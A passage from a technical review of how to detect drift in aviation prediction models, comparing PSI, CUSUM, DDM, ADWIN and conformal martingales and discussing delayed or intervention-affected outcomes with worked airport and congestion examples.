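PSI's weakness in Singh's simulation was false alarms on small batches. With no drift, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch held 50 records, on 12 days at 150 records and on 1.6 days at 200. Sampling noise explains much of this. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/*m*, where *m* is the number of records in the batch. For 50 records that is 0.18, just under the limit. A small airport with 50 landings a day would need to pool at least four days of data before using PSI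 with that limit.

### CUSUM on the arrival predictor

An α of 0.05 means a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a single test. If the monitor repeats the test on a fresh batch every day, it will raise a false alarm about every 20 days, and the chance of at least one in a month is 79 percent. For continuous monitoring, engineers instead use the average run length, which is the average number of points before an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change.

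The simplest sequential method is the three-sigma chart, which raises an alarm when a single point lies more than three standard deviations from the usual average. For normally distributed points, this happens with probability 0.0027 when nothing has changed. The average run length, meaning the average number of points until a false alarm, is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains. The chart tests each point separately, so ten days in a row at two standard deviations from the average do not trigger an alarm.

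CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations. For the arrival predictor, let each point be the average error of one day's landings, counting late arrivals as positive. Subtracting the usual average and dividing by the usual day-to-day standard deviation gives *z*. The monitor stores one number, *S*, which starts at zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running sum *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* makes *S* fall on ordinary days, and not letting *S* go below zero prevents a run of good days from hiding a later change. A second sum with the sign of *z* reversed detects flights that arrive earlier than predicted. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the standard rule of setting *k* to half the shift that the engineers most want to detect, so a *k* of 0.5 is best for a shift of one standard deviation.

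Suppose the daily average has a standard deviation of 1.4 minutes, and a new approach procedure adds about 1.4 minutes to every flight. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the first eight days might go like this:

| Day after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| *S* | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

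CUSUM raises an alarm on the eighth day. No single day comes near three standard deviations, so the chart stays silent.

JMP, a maker of statistics software, publishes average run lengths for both methods, with each watching for changes in either direction. With one point a day, they convert directly to days:

| Lasting bias | In standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
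| None (false alarms) | 0 | 370 days | 465 days |
| 21 seconds | 0.25 | 281 days | 139 days |
| 42 seconds | 0.5 | 155 days | 38 days |
| 63 seconds | 0.75 | 82 days | 17 days |
| 84 seconds | 1 | 44 days | 10 days |

CUSUM detects the new procedure in about a week and a half, compared with six weeks for the chart, and raises a false alarm every 15 months instead of every 12. It loses its speed advantage when the shift is large. CUSUM takes 2.6 days on average to detect a bias of three standard deviations, while the chart takes 2 days, so engineers often run both.

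If each landing is a separate point, then at 100 landings a day CUSUM would detect a shift of one standard deviation after 10 landings, or about two and a half hours, but it would raise a false alarm every 4.7 days. The chart would take 10.6 hours and raise a false alarm every 3.7 days. A shift of one standard deviation would also be larger in minutes. If the errors are normally distributed, PETA's average miss of 3.4 minutes in the air corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.3 minutes for a single flight, which is roughly the effect of the new runway.

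Raising *h* makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only a little. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on radio networks, cites a bound by the statistician Gary Lorden that applies when CUSUM uses the exact likelihood ratio between the old and new distributions. Under this bound, the time between false alarms grows at least as fast as e^*h*, while the delay grows only in proportion to *h*. In the airport example, a standard approximation gives about 1,290 days between false alarms at *h* = 6, and detection takes two days longer.

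The time between false alarms averages 465 days but varies widely, and about 6 percent of monitors would raise one within the first 30 days. If EUROCONTROL ran a separate CUSUM for each of 50 airports, it would see a false alarm at one of them about every nine days.

### DDM, ADWIN and conformal martingales

CUSUM needs a known average and standard deviation. Machine-learning researchers have developed detectors that estimate what they need from the stream itself.

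The Drift Detection Method, DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced, works on predictions that are either right or wrong. An airline could count an arrival prediction as wrong if it misses by more than ten minutes. After *i* flights, DDM calculates the share of wrong predictions so far, *p*, and its standard deviation:

$$s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$$

The Drift Detection Method tracks a model's error rate, *p*, and the standard deviation of that rate, *s*. It stores the values of both from the moment when *p* + *s* was lowest. It gives a warning when the current *p* + *s* reaches the stored *p* plus two stored standard deviations, and it declares drift at three. The model then retrains on the examples that have arrived since the warning.

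Gama and colleagues do not prove a bound on false alarms. They assume the model keeps learning, so that its error rate falls until the data distribution changes. A frozen model's error rate does not fall, so the stored minimum may only reflect a lucky stretch near the start.

DDM also reacts more slowly the longer it runs, because *p* averages over every flight since monitoring began. Suppose the error rate has been 10 percent and a change doubles it to 20 percent. If the stored minimum dates from just before the change, DDM needs about 240 more flights to declare drift when the change comes after 1,000 flights, and about 1,900 when it comes after 100,000. At 100 landings a day, a predictor monitored for nearly three years would run at the doubled error rate for 19 days before the alarm.

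ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to keep a window of recent values, stored in compressed form. After each new value, it tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part with *n*₀ values and a newer part with *n*₁. If the two averages differ by more than ε, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, the basic version uses

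$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

As long as the true average stays constant and the values are independent, the probability of a false alarm at each step is at most δ. The basic test is cautious because this bound has to hold for any distribution within the range. With 500 flights on each side of the cut and a δ of 0.002, the share of wrong predictions has to change by 17 percentage points to trigger an alarm. With 10,000 on each side, 4 points are enough. Because the bound applies to each step separately, it would allow a false alarm every five days at 100 landings a day, although the real rate should be much lower.

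Conformal test martingales limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. For each new landing, the monitor calculates a p-value, the share of flights so far whose error was at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the flights are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor then bets against this. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each landing by a function of the p-value that averages 1 when nothing has changed, such as

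$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,(1.5 - p_t)$$

Unusually large errors have small p-values and increase the capital. If the bets are fair, a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville limits the chance of the capital ever reaching 100 to 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. Fourteen landings in a row with p-values of 0.1 would trigger an alarm set at 100.

This guarantee also delays detection. With this bet, the capital typically shrinks by about 4 percent per landing while nothing is wrong. After a quiet month, it is so small that the same run of bad landings would have to continue for about 420 flights, instead of 14, to trigger an alarm. The monitor can avoid this by restoring the capital to 1 whenever it falls below that, just as CUSUM resets to zero. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the average run length, which is at least 100 landings with a limit of 100. Slow changes can also be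 hard to detect because new flights join the set used for comparison. If an airline replaces its fleet one aircraft at a time, that set may change almost as quickly as the traffic, and the p-values then barely move.

### Seasons, storms and correlated flights

The guarantees for CUSUM, ADWIN and martingales all assume that, without drift, flights or days are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is not true of air traffic.

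If winter makes arrivals an average of 42 seconds later relative to their predictions, CUSUM will take an average of 38 days to raise an alarm, so it will raise one in most winters. Comparing each December with the previous December removes the regular seasonal effect, but PETA's training data contain only one complete winter, which is not enough to show how much winters differ.

If thunderstorms push one day's average error to six standard deviations, *S* rises by 5.5 and crosses the alarm limit that day, even though traffic will be normal the next day. Engineers can cap *z*, for example at 2, so that no day adds more than 1.5 and an alarm takes at least four days. The cap would also delay detection of the new runway, which shifts the daily average by nearly three standard deviations, from about three days to at least four.

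Flights on the same day share the same wind, controllers and congestion, so their errors are correlated. If single flights have a standard deviation σ and each pair has a correlation ρ, the average of *n* flights has the standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

For 100 independent flights with a standard deviation of 4.3 minutes, the daily average has a standard deviation of 0.43 minutes. A correlation of 0.1 between flights raises it to 1.4 minutes, the value in the CUSUM example. An engineer who assumed independence would set the three-sigma limits at ±1.3 minutes, and the chart would raise a false alarm on 36 percent of days instead of once a year. Measuring the standard deviation from past daily averages avoids this mistake, but bad weather often lasts for several days, so successive daily averages are correlated too. Conformal p-values have the same weakness, because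 correlated flights are not exchangeable.

Monitoring more inputs causes more false alarms. Fourteen independent KS tests at an α of 0.05 would raise at least one false alarm on 51 percent of days. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. For the airport with 200 recent flights, this raises the limit on *D* from 0.097 to 0.127, so each test becomes less sensitive. The correction covers only one day's tests, so a false alarm would still occur about every 20 days.

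Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms for the KS test and MMD, but the result tables give the same figures with and without it. The uncorrected KS test raised false alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days in 30, far fewer than 14 uncorrected tests should produce. The software probably applied the correction in both cases, so we can learn little about its effect from Singh's results.

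### Input changes that do no harm

A change in the inputs may not harm predictions and may even improve them. If the share of flights in snow falls from 20 percent to 2 percent, PSI is 0.45, the same as when it rises from 2 percent to 20 percent, but the average error in the earlier example falls from 7.0 to 5.2 minutes. An input test can also miss a change that makes predictions worse. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to a criminal-justice dataset, and a test on the age column missed a subtle change that raised the model's false positives.

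*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore proposes testing for harm directly. Engineers measure the model's average error on reference data, *R*₀, and choose a tolerance ε. A shift counts as harmful when the running average of the error exceeds their sum:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i > R_0 + \varepsilon$$

The test calculates a range that contains the true running average at every moment with, say, 95 percent probability. It raises an alarm when the bottom of that range is above the limit. Because the 95 percent covers all moments together, engineers can check the result after every landing without adding false alarms. The increase in snow from 2 to 20 percent adds 1.8 minutes, so it would count as harmful with a tolerance of one minute but not with a tolerance of two.

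The running average makes this test slow to detect a rise in error after a long period of normal performance. If the predictor's average error rises by four minutes after 300 normal days, the running average takes another 100 days to exceed a one-minute tolerance. Restarting the average at regular intervals shortens the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

The test also needs true outcomes, which may come late or never. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with a second model's estimates of them. This can work in snow, if the second model has learned that snowy flights are hard to predict. It fails for the new runway, because the second model will estimate the same errors as before.

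Knowing that predictions have become worse does not reveal what to do. New data on the same relation between inputs and outcomes may be of little use, whereas a changed relation calls for a new model. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, separates the two cases by training a pair of classifiers to tell recent examples from reference ones. The first sees only the inputs *X*, and the second also sees the outcomes *Y*. If *Z* marks which batch an example came from, the information that the two classifiers can extract about it divides into two parts:

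$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X)$$

The first part measures data drift. The second measures concept drift, and in theory it is exactly zero when only the mix of inputs has changed. At the airport with the new runway, the first classifier would do no better than chance, while the second could use the extra four minutes. Oda's monitor reports when the two batches overlap too little to compare. For example, if an airline has replaced its whole fleet, no statistical test could show whether the old relation still holds for the retired aircraft.

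Oda also tested whether the diagnosis was useful. After a change in the relation, retraining raised a model's accuracy from 60 to 86 percent. After a pure change in the inputs, retraining on 2,000 labelled examples raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Unnecessary retraining would take more work in aviation, where the new version of a frozen model also needs approval.

### How the detectors compare

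Oda ran several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples, some with no drift and the rest with a change halfway through. The detectors used their default settings:

| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay in examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on the subtler concept drift | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
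| D3, a classifier that sees only inputs | 0% | All concept drift | 1,000 |
| Oda's two classifiers | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

When Oda tuned the Page–Hinkley test to raise no false alarms on streams without drift, the test missed every case of the subtler concept drift. DDM raised false alarms at every setting. Oda's method did best, but Oda also designed the benchmark. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9 percent. The method's detection delay would be 5 to 17 days at the example airport. When outcomes arrived 1,000 examples late, it detected concept drift later by the same amount.

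Oda also reimplemented *WATCH* (2025), which uses conformal martingales but reweights the examples so that mild changes in the inputs do not trigger an alarm. It detected an obvious concept change within 34 to 51 examples, many times faster than Oda's method, but missed the subtler change in three of five cases.

DDM looks much better in the largest of these comparisons. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets. DDM and Page–Hinkley were slow but had among the fewest false alarms, while ADWIN caught the most changes but raised more false alarms. No detector was best on every measure, and gradual drift was generally harder to detect than sudden drift.

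The disagreement about DDM may come from the models the detectors monitored. On one stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms when monitoring a simple probabilistic model, but only 1,408 when monitoring a decision tree. CUSUM's averages varied less, from 28,891 to 91,195 across three models. This variation is a good reason to test a detector on PETA's own past errors before trusting a published ranking, especially since the benchmark's models kept learning and PETA is frozen.

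Kanneganti, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service*, come closest to aviation. One of their five datasets contains 539,395 records of US airline flights and delays, but the drift in it is artificial. They wanted to separate drift that harms a model from input changes that don't, without using true outcomes. Their detector weights each change in the inputs by how strongly those inputs influence the model's predictions, and an adaptive version also varies how much recent data it considers. On the airline data, the results were:

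| Detector | Accuracy | Harmful drift missed |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 65% | 44% |
| MMD | 65% | 44% |
| D3 | 60% | 100% |
| STUDD, which watches how well a second model imitates the first | 68% | 100% |
| SCSD, a repeated test with a classifier | 42% | 0% |
| Kanneganti and colleagues, fixed | 90% | 31% |
| Kanneganti and colleagues, adaptive | 96% | 18% |

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most of the cases were harmless, and a detector that never raises an alarm gets all of those right. STUDD missed all the harmful drift but still had higher accuracy than ADWIN. SCSD caught all the harmful drift but raised 465 false alarms.

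The new detector's lead is also hard to interpret because Kanneganti and colleagues built it with a sample in which 40 percent of the examples had already drifted, in the same four patterns that they used for testing. An airline would rarely have examples of its future drift. And since the detector uses no outcomes, it could not detect the new runway. *Improving Real-Time Concept Drift Detection using a Hybrid Transformer-Autoencoder Framework* (2025) likewise used artificial drift, which it added to airline passenger records.

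Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, studied a real change, though not in aviation data. Their system monitored the processor and memory use of seven programs that directed four small driverless vehicles in a parking test. It raised a drift alarm only when three detectors agreed: a Page–Hinkley test, a KS test with a fixed limit of 0.15 on *D*, and a count of points with an unusually large Mahalanobis distance. All three agreed within about ten minutes of a software update. After the update, the fault-detection model's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining raised it to 0.65.

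This was a single event, and the published figures do not quite fit the stated rule for the third detector. It was supposed to respond only if the share of unusual points at least doubled and also rose by 50 percentage points. The share rose from 41 to 60 percent, which meets neither condition. Before the update, the KS test value was 0.1475, just below its limit.

Requiring detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more changes. If each of three independent detectors caught 80 percent of changes, all three would agree on only 51 percent. Detectors that monitor the same data are not independent, so they will agree more often than that, on false alarms as well as real changes. These three detectors also monitor only inputs. On the arrival predictor, none of them would respond to the new runway, so a rule requiring agreement could not detect it. Replacing one of them with a CUSUM on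 prediction errors would help only if the CUSUM could raise an alarm without the other two.

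## Measuring accuracy when outcomes arrive late or are changed by the prediction

Only prediction errors reveal the new runway, and engineers cannot calculate them until they know the true outcomes. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that true outcomes are often unavailable while a model is running. Engineers then use changes in the inputs or in the mix of predictions as stand-ins.

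### How long the outcome takes

| Prediction | Wait for the outcome | What can hide the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic in a piece of airspace, 30 minutes ahead | 30 minutes | Managers reroute flights |
| Landing time, in the last hour of flight | Up to an hour | Controllers speed up or delay the aircraft |
| Engine fault | Months | Mechanics replace the part |
| Collision | Seconds, or never | The pilots turn away |

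Waiting for outcomes adds to the detection delay. Suppose a model warns that an engine part will fail within 500 flights. At four flights a day, it can take 125 days to learn that a warning was false. A CUSUM that needs ten daily points to detect a change would then raise its alarm up to 135 days after the change.

Early outcomes can also make a model look too accurate, because the flights with the shortest delays land first. Suppose the arrival predictor predicts that 100 flights will land at noon, and 90 land three minutes late while ten land an hour late. At 12:10, the average error of the flights that have landed is 3 minutes. Once all 100 have landed, it is 8.7 minutes. A monitor can avoid this underestimate by grouping flights by when they were due and waiting until nearly the whole group has landed before calculating the error.

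NASA ran two monitors on a machine-learning system that predicts runways, taxi times and landing times at Dallas/Fort Worth. In *Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, Coupe, Amblard and colleagues describe a fast monitor that scores predictions within hours, which helps engineers find faults, and a slow one that processes each day's flights overnight and tracks drift over months.

The fast monitor also records whether a model's inputs later proved correct, because some of those inputs are predictions. In one sample of departure-runway predictions, the model was right in 87.9 percent of the 66 cases with correct inputs and 81.5 percent of the 27 cases with at least one wrong input. With a sample this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. Over months, the same comparison could show whether the runway model had got worse or only its input data had.

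One of NASA's models predicts unimpeded taxi time, which is how long an aircraft would take from gate to runway with nothing in its way. Most aircraft are held up somewhere, so there is almost never a true value to compare with the prediction. Coupe and colleagues could only compare the model's times with those from the older system, which were 1.48 minutes shorter on average, and they could not tell which were more accurate. They then looked at predicted take-off times, which depend on the taxi time and can be compared with actual take-off times. The standard deviation of the error was 6.3 minutes with the new system and 6.6 with the old. This check is indirect, since an error elsewhere in the calculation could cancel an error in the taxi time.

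### A correct forecast scored as an error

Traffic managers divide airspace into sectors, each with a limit on how many flights its controllers can handle. Suppose the limit is 40 flights an hour and a tool forecasts 50. The managers reroute 12 flights, 38 enter the sector, and there is no congestion. A program that compares the forecast with the outcome records a false alarm and an error of 12 flights, although about 50 flights would have entered the sector without the rerouting.

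Over many hours, this effect can make a good tool look useless. Suppose the tool issues 200 warnings and 800 all-clears in 1,000 hours. Managers act on 90 percent of the warnings, and rerouting always works. They also notice and prevent half of the congestion that the tool misses.

| | If nobody rerouted flights | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Congested hours after 200 warnings | 160 | 16 |
| Warnings that look correct | 80% | 8% |
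| Congested hours after 800 all-clears | 40 | 20 |
| All-clears that look correct | 95% | 97.5% |

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe the same pattern in hospitals, using the example of a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, the model's warnings look less accurate than they are, and its predictions of no readmission look more accurate than they are.

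The same effect can hide drift. Suppose a new route structure cuts the share of warnings that would be correct without rerouting from 80 to 40 percent. The managers sense that something is wrong and now act on 80 percent of warnings instead of 90. Out of 200 warnings, they leave 40 alone, and congestion follows 16 of those. The tool still scores 8 percent, the same as before the change.

A prediction can also make itself come true. Dalmau and colleagues mention that a thunderstorm forecast might change what people do and so cause delays even if no storm arrives, but they leave the question aside. At Dallas/Fort Worth, NASA's older system predicted the departure runway correctly 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 93.2 percent for the new one. However, the older system used a plan in which controllers had assigned the runways, so its score mostly measures how often they followed their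 own plan.

Engineers can test whether predictions influence outcomes by issuing some at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing this while collecting data, before anyone deploys a model. Randomness matters because real warnings go to busier hours, which would differ from the other hours anyway. Suppose congestion follows a random all-clear with probability α₀ and a random warning with probability α₁, and let *m* be the average of the two. The number of cases needed in each group is then about

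$$N = \frac{7.68\,m(1-m)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

In the congestion example, a fifth of all hours would be congested without rerouting. Managers would prevent half of that congestion after a random all-clear and 90 percent of it after a random warning, so the probability of congestion would be 0.10 after an all-clear and 0.02 after a warning. The formula then gives 68 hours per group. If a warning only reduced the probability from 0.10 to 0.09, the test would need about 6,600 hours per group. With *N* hours per group, the test detects the effect only about half the time, and an 80 percent chance of detection takes roughly twice as many.

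This test should be run in a simulator with real managers, because giving random warnings to managers who are handling real traffic would be reckless. The test also averages over all conditions, so it could miss an effect that appears only in thunderstorms. This limitation follows from Gower-Winter and Krempl's assumption that the influence is the same for every input.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a model receives live data and records its predictions, but nobody acts on them, so they cannot change its score. Other interventions can still make the outcomes in the trial differ from those the model is meant to predict. For example, if nobody intervened, congestion might follow 160 of a model's 200 warnings, a score of 80 percent. If managers using existing forecasts already prevent half of that congestion, congestion will follow only 80 of the warnings, and the model will score 40 percent.

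The live trial of PETA came close to shadow mode, because none of the six organisations that answered a survey had based operational decisions on its predictions. The predictions therefore probably had almost no effect on the outcomes used to measure their accuracy. For the same reason, the trial does not show how accurate PETA would be once airlines planned gates and crews around it.

NASA ran the machine-learning system and the older one in parallel, according to Coupe's conference slides. Both systems faced the same storms and traffic, so a change that affected only one of them would point to a fault in that system. The new system predicted landing times to within two minutes for 78.9 percent of flights, compared with 66.1 percent for the old one. The spreads of their errors rose and fell together over the summer, which suggests that the conditions caused most of the variation.

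Engineers could keep an old system running in shadow mode after approval as a permanent reference. But once managers act on the new tool's forecasts, they also prevent the congestion that the old system forecast. Both systems' accuracy scores then fall, which distorts the comparison.

### Scoring only the cases where nobody intervened

In the 1,000 hours, managers did not act on 20 warnings, and congestion followed 16 of them. That gives the correct score of 80 percent, but only because the example assumes that managers chose those 20 warnings at random. If they had not acted on the warnings they doubted, congestion might have followed only five, and the tool would have scored 25 percent.

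*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) gives two conditions under which a monitor can ignore the interventions, provided it compares predictions and outcomes among similar cases. Either the recorded data must include every factor that affects both the choice to intervene and the outcome, or the bias in that choice must stay constant over time. Under the second condition, the monitor's score may be wrong, but a fall in it still reveals drift. Neither condition would hold if congestion managers began to distrust the tool because of something they saw on the radar that nobody recorded. The method is also weak where interventions cover the cases on which the tool has become less accurate. For example, if managers reroute flights after every thunderstorm warning, the monitor has no thunderstorm warnings left to score.

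When managers intervene more often in some conditions than in others, engineers can correct for it with weights. For *n* warnings, let *U* be 1 if managers left a warning alone, *C* be 1 if congestion followed, and *p* be the probability that they would leave such a warning alone. The estimated share of correct warnings is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{U_i\,C_i}{p_i}$$

If managers leave alone half of the ordinary warnings and 5 percent of the storm warnings, each ordinary warning left alone counts twice and each storm warning left alone counts 20 times. A few storm warnings can then change the estimate substantially. The formula fails if any *p* is zero, and Feng and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as a model gets more accurate, because people trust it and stop leaving its warnings alone.

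Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change in patients' risk and compared an uncorrected CUSUM with six corrected versions. The uncorrected version detected the change fastest when it affected all patients, because its score had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest in other cases. The most sensitive corrected method checked whether the predicted risk was more extreme than the actual risk under the treatment each patient received. This method does not need *p*, but a congestion tool would have to make two forecasts to use it, one with rerouting and one without.

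Randomising the intervention would make *p* known exactly. In the simulation, this sped up detection when the change affected the treatment doctors rarely chose, but slowed it down when the change affected the usual one. In air traffic, leaving randomly chosen congestion warnings unanswered could overload controllers, so randomisation suits forecasts where a mistake causes a delay of a few minutes at a gate.

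### Replay and expert review

Engineers can also replay the recorded traffic in a simulator, leave out the rerouting, and count how many flights would have entered the sector. This assumes the simulator correctly models what the pilots and controllers would have done. If the simulator still contains last year's routes, it has drifted too, and its count may match an outdated forecast.

Replaying an avoided collision means extending both flight paths as if neither aircraft had turned. At 230 metres a second, a one-degree error in heading shifts an aircraft's projected position 160 metres sideways after 40 seconds. That is more than the width of any airliner, so the replay can usually give only a probability of collision. Extending the paths this way also means assuming that the pilots would not have seen each other in time.

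The remaining way to get outcomes is to ask experts to judge a random sample of cases. Suppose a model is normally right 95 percent of the time, and an airline wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall to 90 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If *p*₀ is the normal accuracy and *p*₁ the reduced one, the sample needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

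which is about 150 cases. Noticing a fall to 94 percent would take about 3,100. Those figures are for a single audit of independent cases. Monthly audits need the limits for repeated testing that sequential methods provide, and reviewers should spread the cases over many days, because flights on the same day tend to go wrong together.

A simple random sample has to be very large to measure how well a tool predicts rare events. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) gives a European average of three go-arounds per 1,000 approaches. At that rate, a random sample of 150 approaches has a 64 percent chance of containing no go-arounds. Suppose a tool predicts 80 percent of go-arounds, and its owner wants to measure that share to within 10 percentage points. The owner would need a sample with about 62 go-arounds, which means about 20,000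 approaches.

When Beller and colleagues built such a tool, they had to check whether a program had correctly labelled each recorded approach as a landing or a go-around. They inspected some of the go-arounds by eye, which would reveal any mislabelled landings. Searching the landings for missed go-arounds was nearly impossible, so they compared the program's monthly totals with an air traffic control provider's counts. The totals could agree by chance if the two kinds of mistake cancelled out, but the visual checks make that less likely.

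An audit also depends on the experts being right. If they misjudge 5 percent of yes-or-no cases at random, a model that is 95 percent accurate will agree with them only 90.5 percent of the time. That 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the drop the audit was meant to detect. If the experts can see the model's answer, they may be inclined to agree with it, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. For the rerouted flights, they have to judge what would have happened without the reroute, which is harder than checking a record of what happened.

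### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers give a confidence with each answer, such as a 90 percent probability of congestion. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi, 2021) uses the change in average confidence to estimate accuracy on new data. If a model was 90 percent accurate on its test data and its average confidence has since dropped from 92 to 85 percent, the simplest estimate subtracts the same 7 points from its accuracy, giving 83 percent.

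On several realistic image datasets, this approach estimated accuracy with over 46 percent less error than other methods. Measures of the distance between the old and new data, including MMD, did not estimate accuracy reliably. This is another reason not to treat an alarm from an input test as a measure of harm.

The method assumes that confidence falls when accuracy does. It would therefore miss the new runway, which doesn't change the inputs and so doesn't change the confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy from inputs alone without an assumption about what kind of change has happened. An estimate is possible if the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same and the new inputs all fall within the range of the old ones.

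The congestion tool shows how much depends on the assumption. In shadow mode, with nobody rerouting flights, it gives warnings in 20 percent of hours and 80 percent of them are correct. Suppose the share of hours with warnings rises to 35 percent, and no outcomes are available yet. Three explanations fit:

- Congestion has doubled but looks the same as before. The tool still catches 80 percent of it and still gives warnings in 5 percent of the other hours, so 91 percent of its warnings are now correct.
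- The kind of traffic that triggers warnings has become more common, but each warning is as likely to be right as before, so 80 percent are correct.
- Congestion is as common as before and the extra warnings are all false, so 46 percent are correct.

Statisticians call the first explanation label shift. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to calculate a confidence interval under that assumption, using old labelled data to learn how often the model confuses one class with another. But the interval accounts only for sampling uncertainty, so it can be narrow and wrong if the third explanation is the true one.

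*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore advises engineers to state first how they think the data have changed. If they can verify that the data changed in that way, they may not need new outcomes. Otherwise, they need an audit with labelled data from the new conditions. This is easy for an arrival predictor, because the outcomes arrive within hours. Engine fault outcomes take months, which gives engineers more reason to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, but an ageing engine changes the relation between inputs and outcomes and so breaks the assumption behind those estimates.

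### Measured drift in aviation models

Few studies have measured how much accuracy aviation models lose over time. In *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift*, Giusti, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) found 141 papers on delay prediction. Most split their data into training and test sets without regard to time, which hides drift because the model has already trained on examples from the test period.

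Giusti and colleagues avoided this mistake with data from Brazil's ten busiest airports. They trained models on one to three years of domestic flights and tested them on the following year, for every year from 2004 to 2018. The models predicted whether a flight would leave more than 15 minutes late. The researchers trained some models only once, retrained others every year, and retrained a third group only when the share of delayed flights had changed significantly, which it had in about 62 percent of the yearly comparisons.

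Models with retraining took more of the top places than models trained once, but four of the five strategies allowed retraining, so they would have taken most of the top places by chance. Retraining every year was the most common strategy among the five best results, which is somewhat more convincing evidence. The study gives no single figure for the accuracy that a frozen model lost each year. Its drift test measures only how common delays are, so it cannot separate data drift from concept drift.

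The collapse of air traffic in 2020 was a much larger change. *Aeolus* (2025), a collection of US flight data, includes an experiment in which models predicted arrival delays in September and October 2020. Training the models only on July and August, instead of March to August, left out the four most disrupted months and raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points. It also raised the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one, by 0.023. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and one model trained on all six months had an AUC of only 0.61, so these models were poor to begin with.

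The two studies had opposite results on whether keeping more old data helps. In Brazil, about half of the best results came from three-year training periods, although only a third of the combinations used them. In the United States in 2020, four extra months of data made the results worse, probably because the first months of the pandemic were unlike the months that followed, whereas ordinary years are similar to one another. The US experiment does not show how much accuracy a model trained in 2019 would have lost in April 2020, or how quickly, which is what the operator of a frozen model would most want to know.

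PETA's trial appeared to show drift. Its advantage over EUROCONTROL's existing system was smaller in the later months of the trial than in the test period and the first months. Dalmau and colleagues considered whether the models needed retraining, then found that flow managers were holding back fewer flights. PETA improves on the existing system most for held flights, because that system tends to overestimate their delays.

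PETA's advantage over the existing system can shrink without either model getting worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that the existing system is wrong by 30 minutes on held flights and 10 on others, and PETA by 20 and 9. If half of the flights are held, PETA reduces the average error by 28 percent. If a tenth are held, the reduction is only 16 percent, although PETA's own average error has fallen from 14.5 to 10.1 minutes. This is data drift in the terms used here, since the mix of flights changed, but retraining would do little about it. An airline that monitors PETA should therefore track held flights separately and measure PETA's own error as well as its advantage over the existing system.

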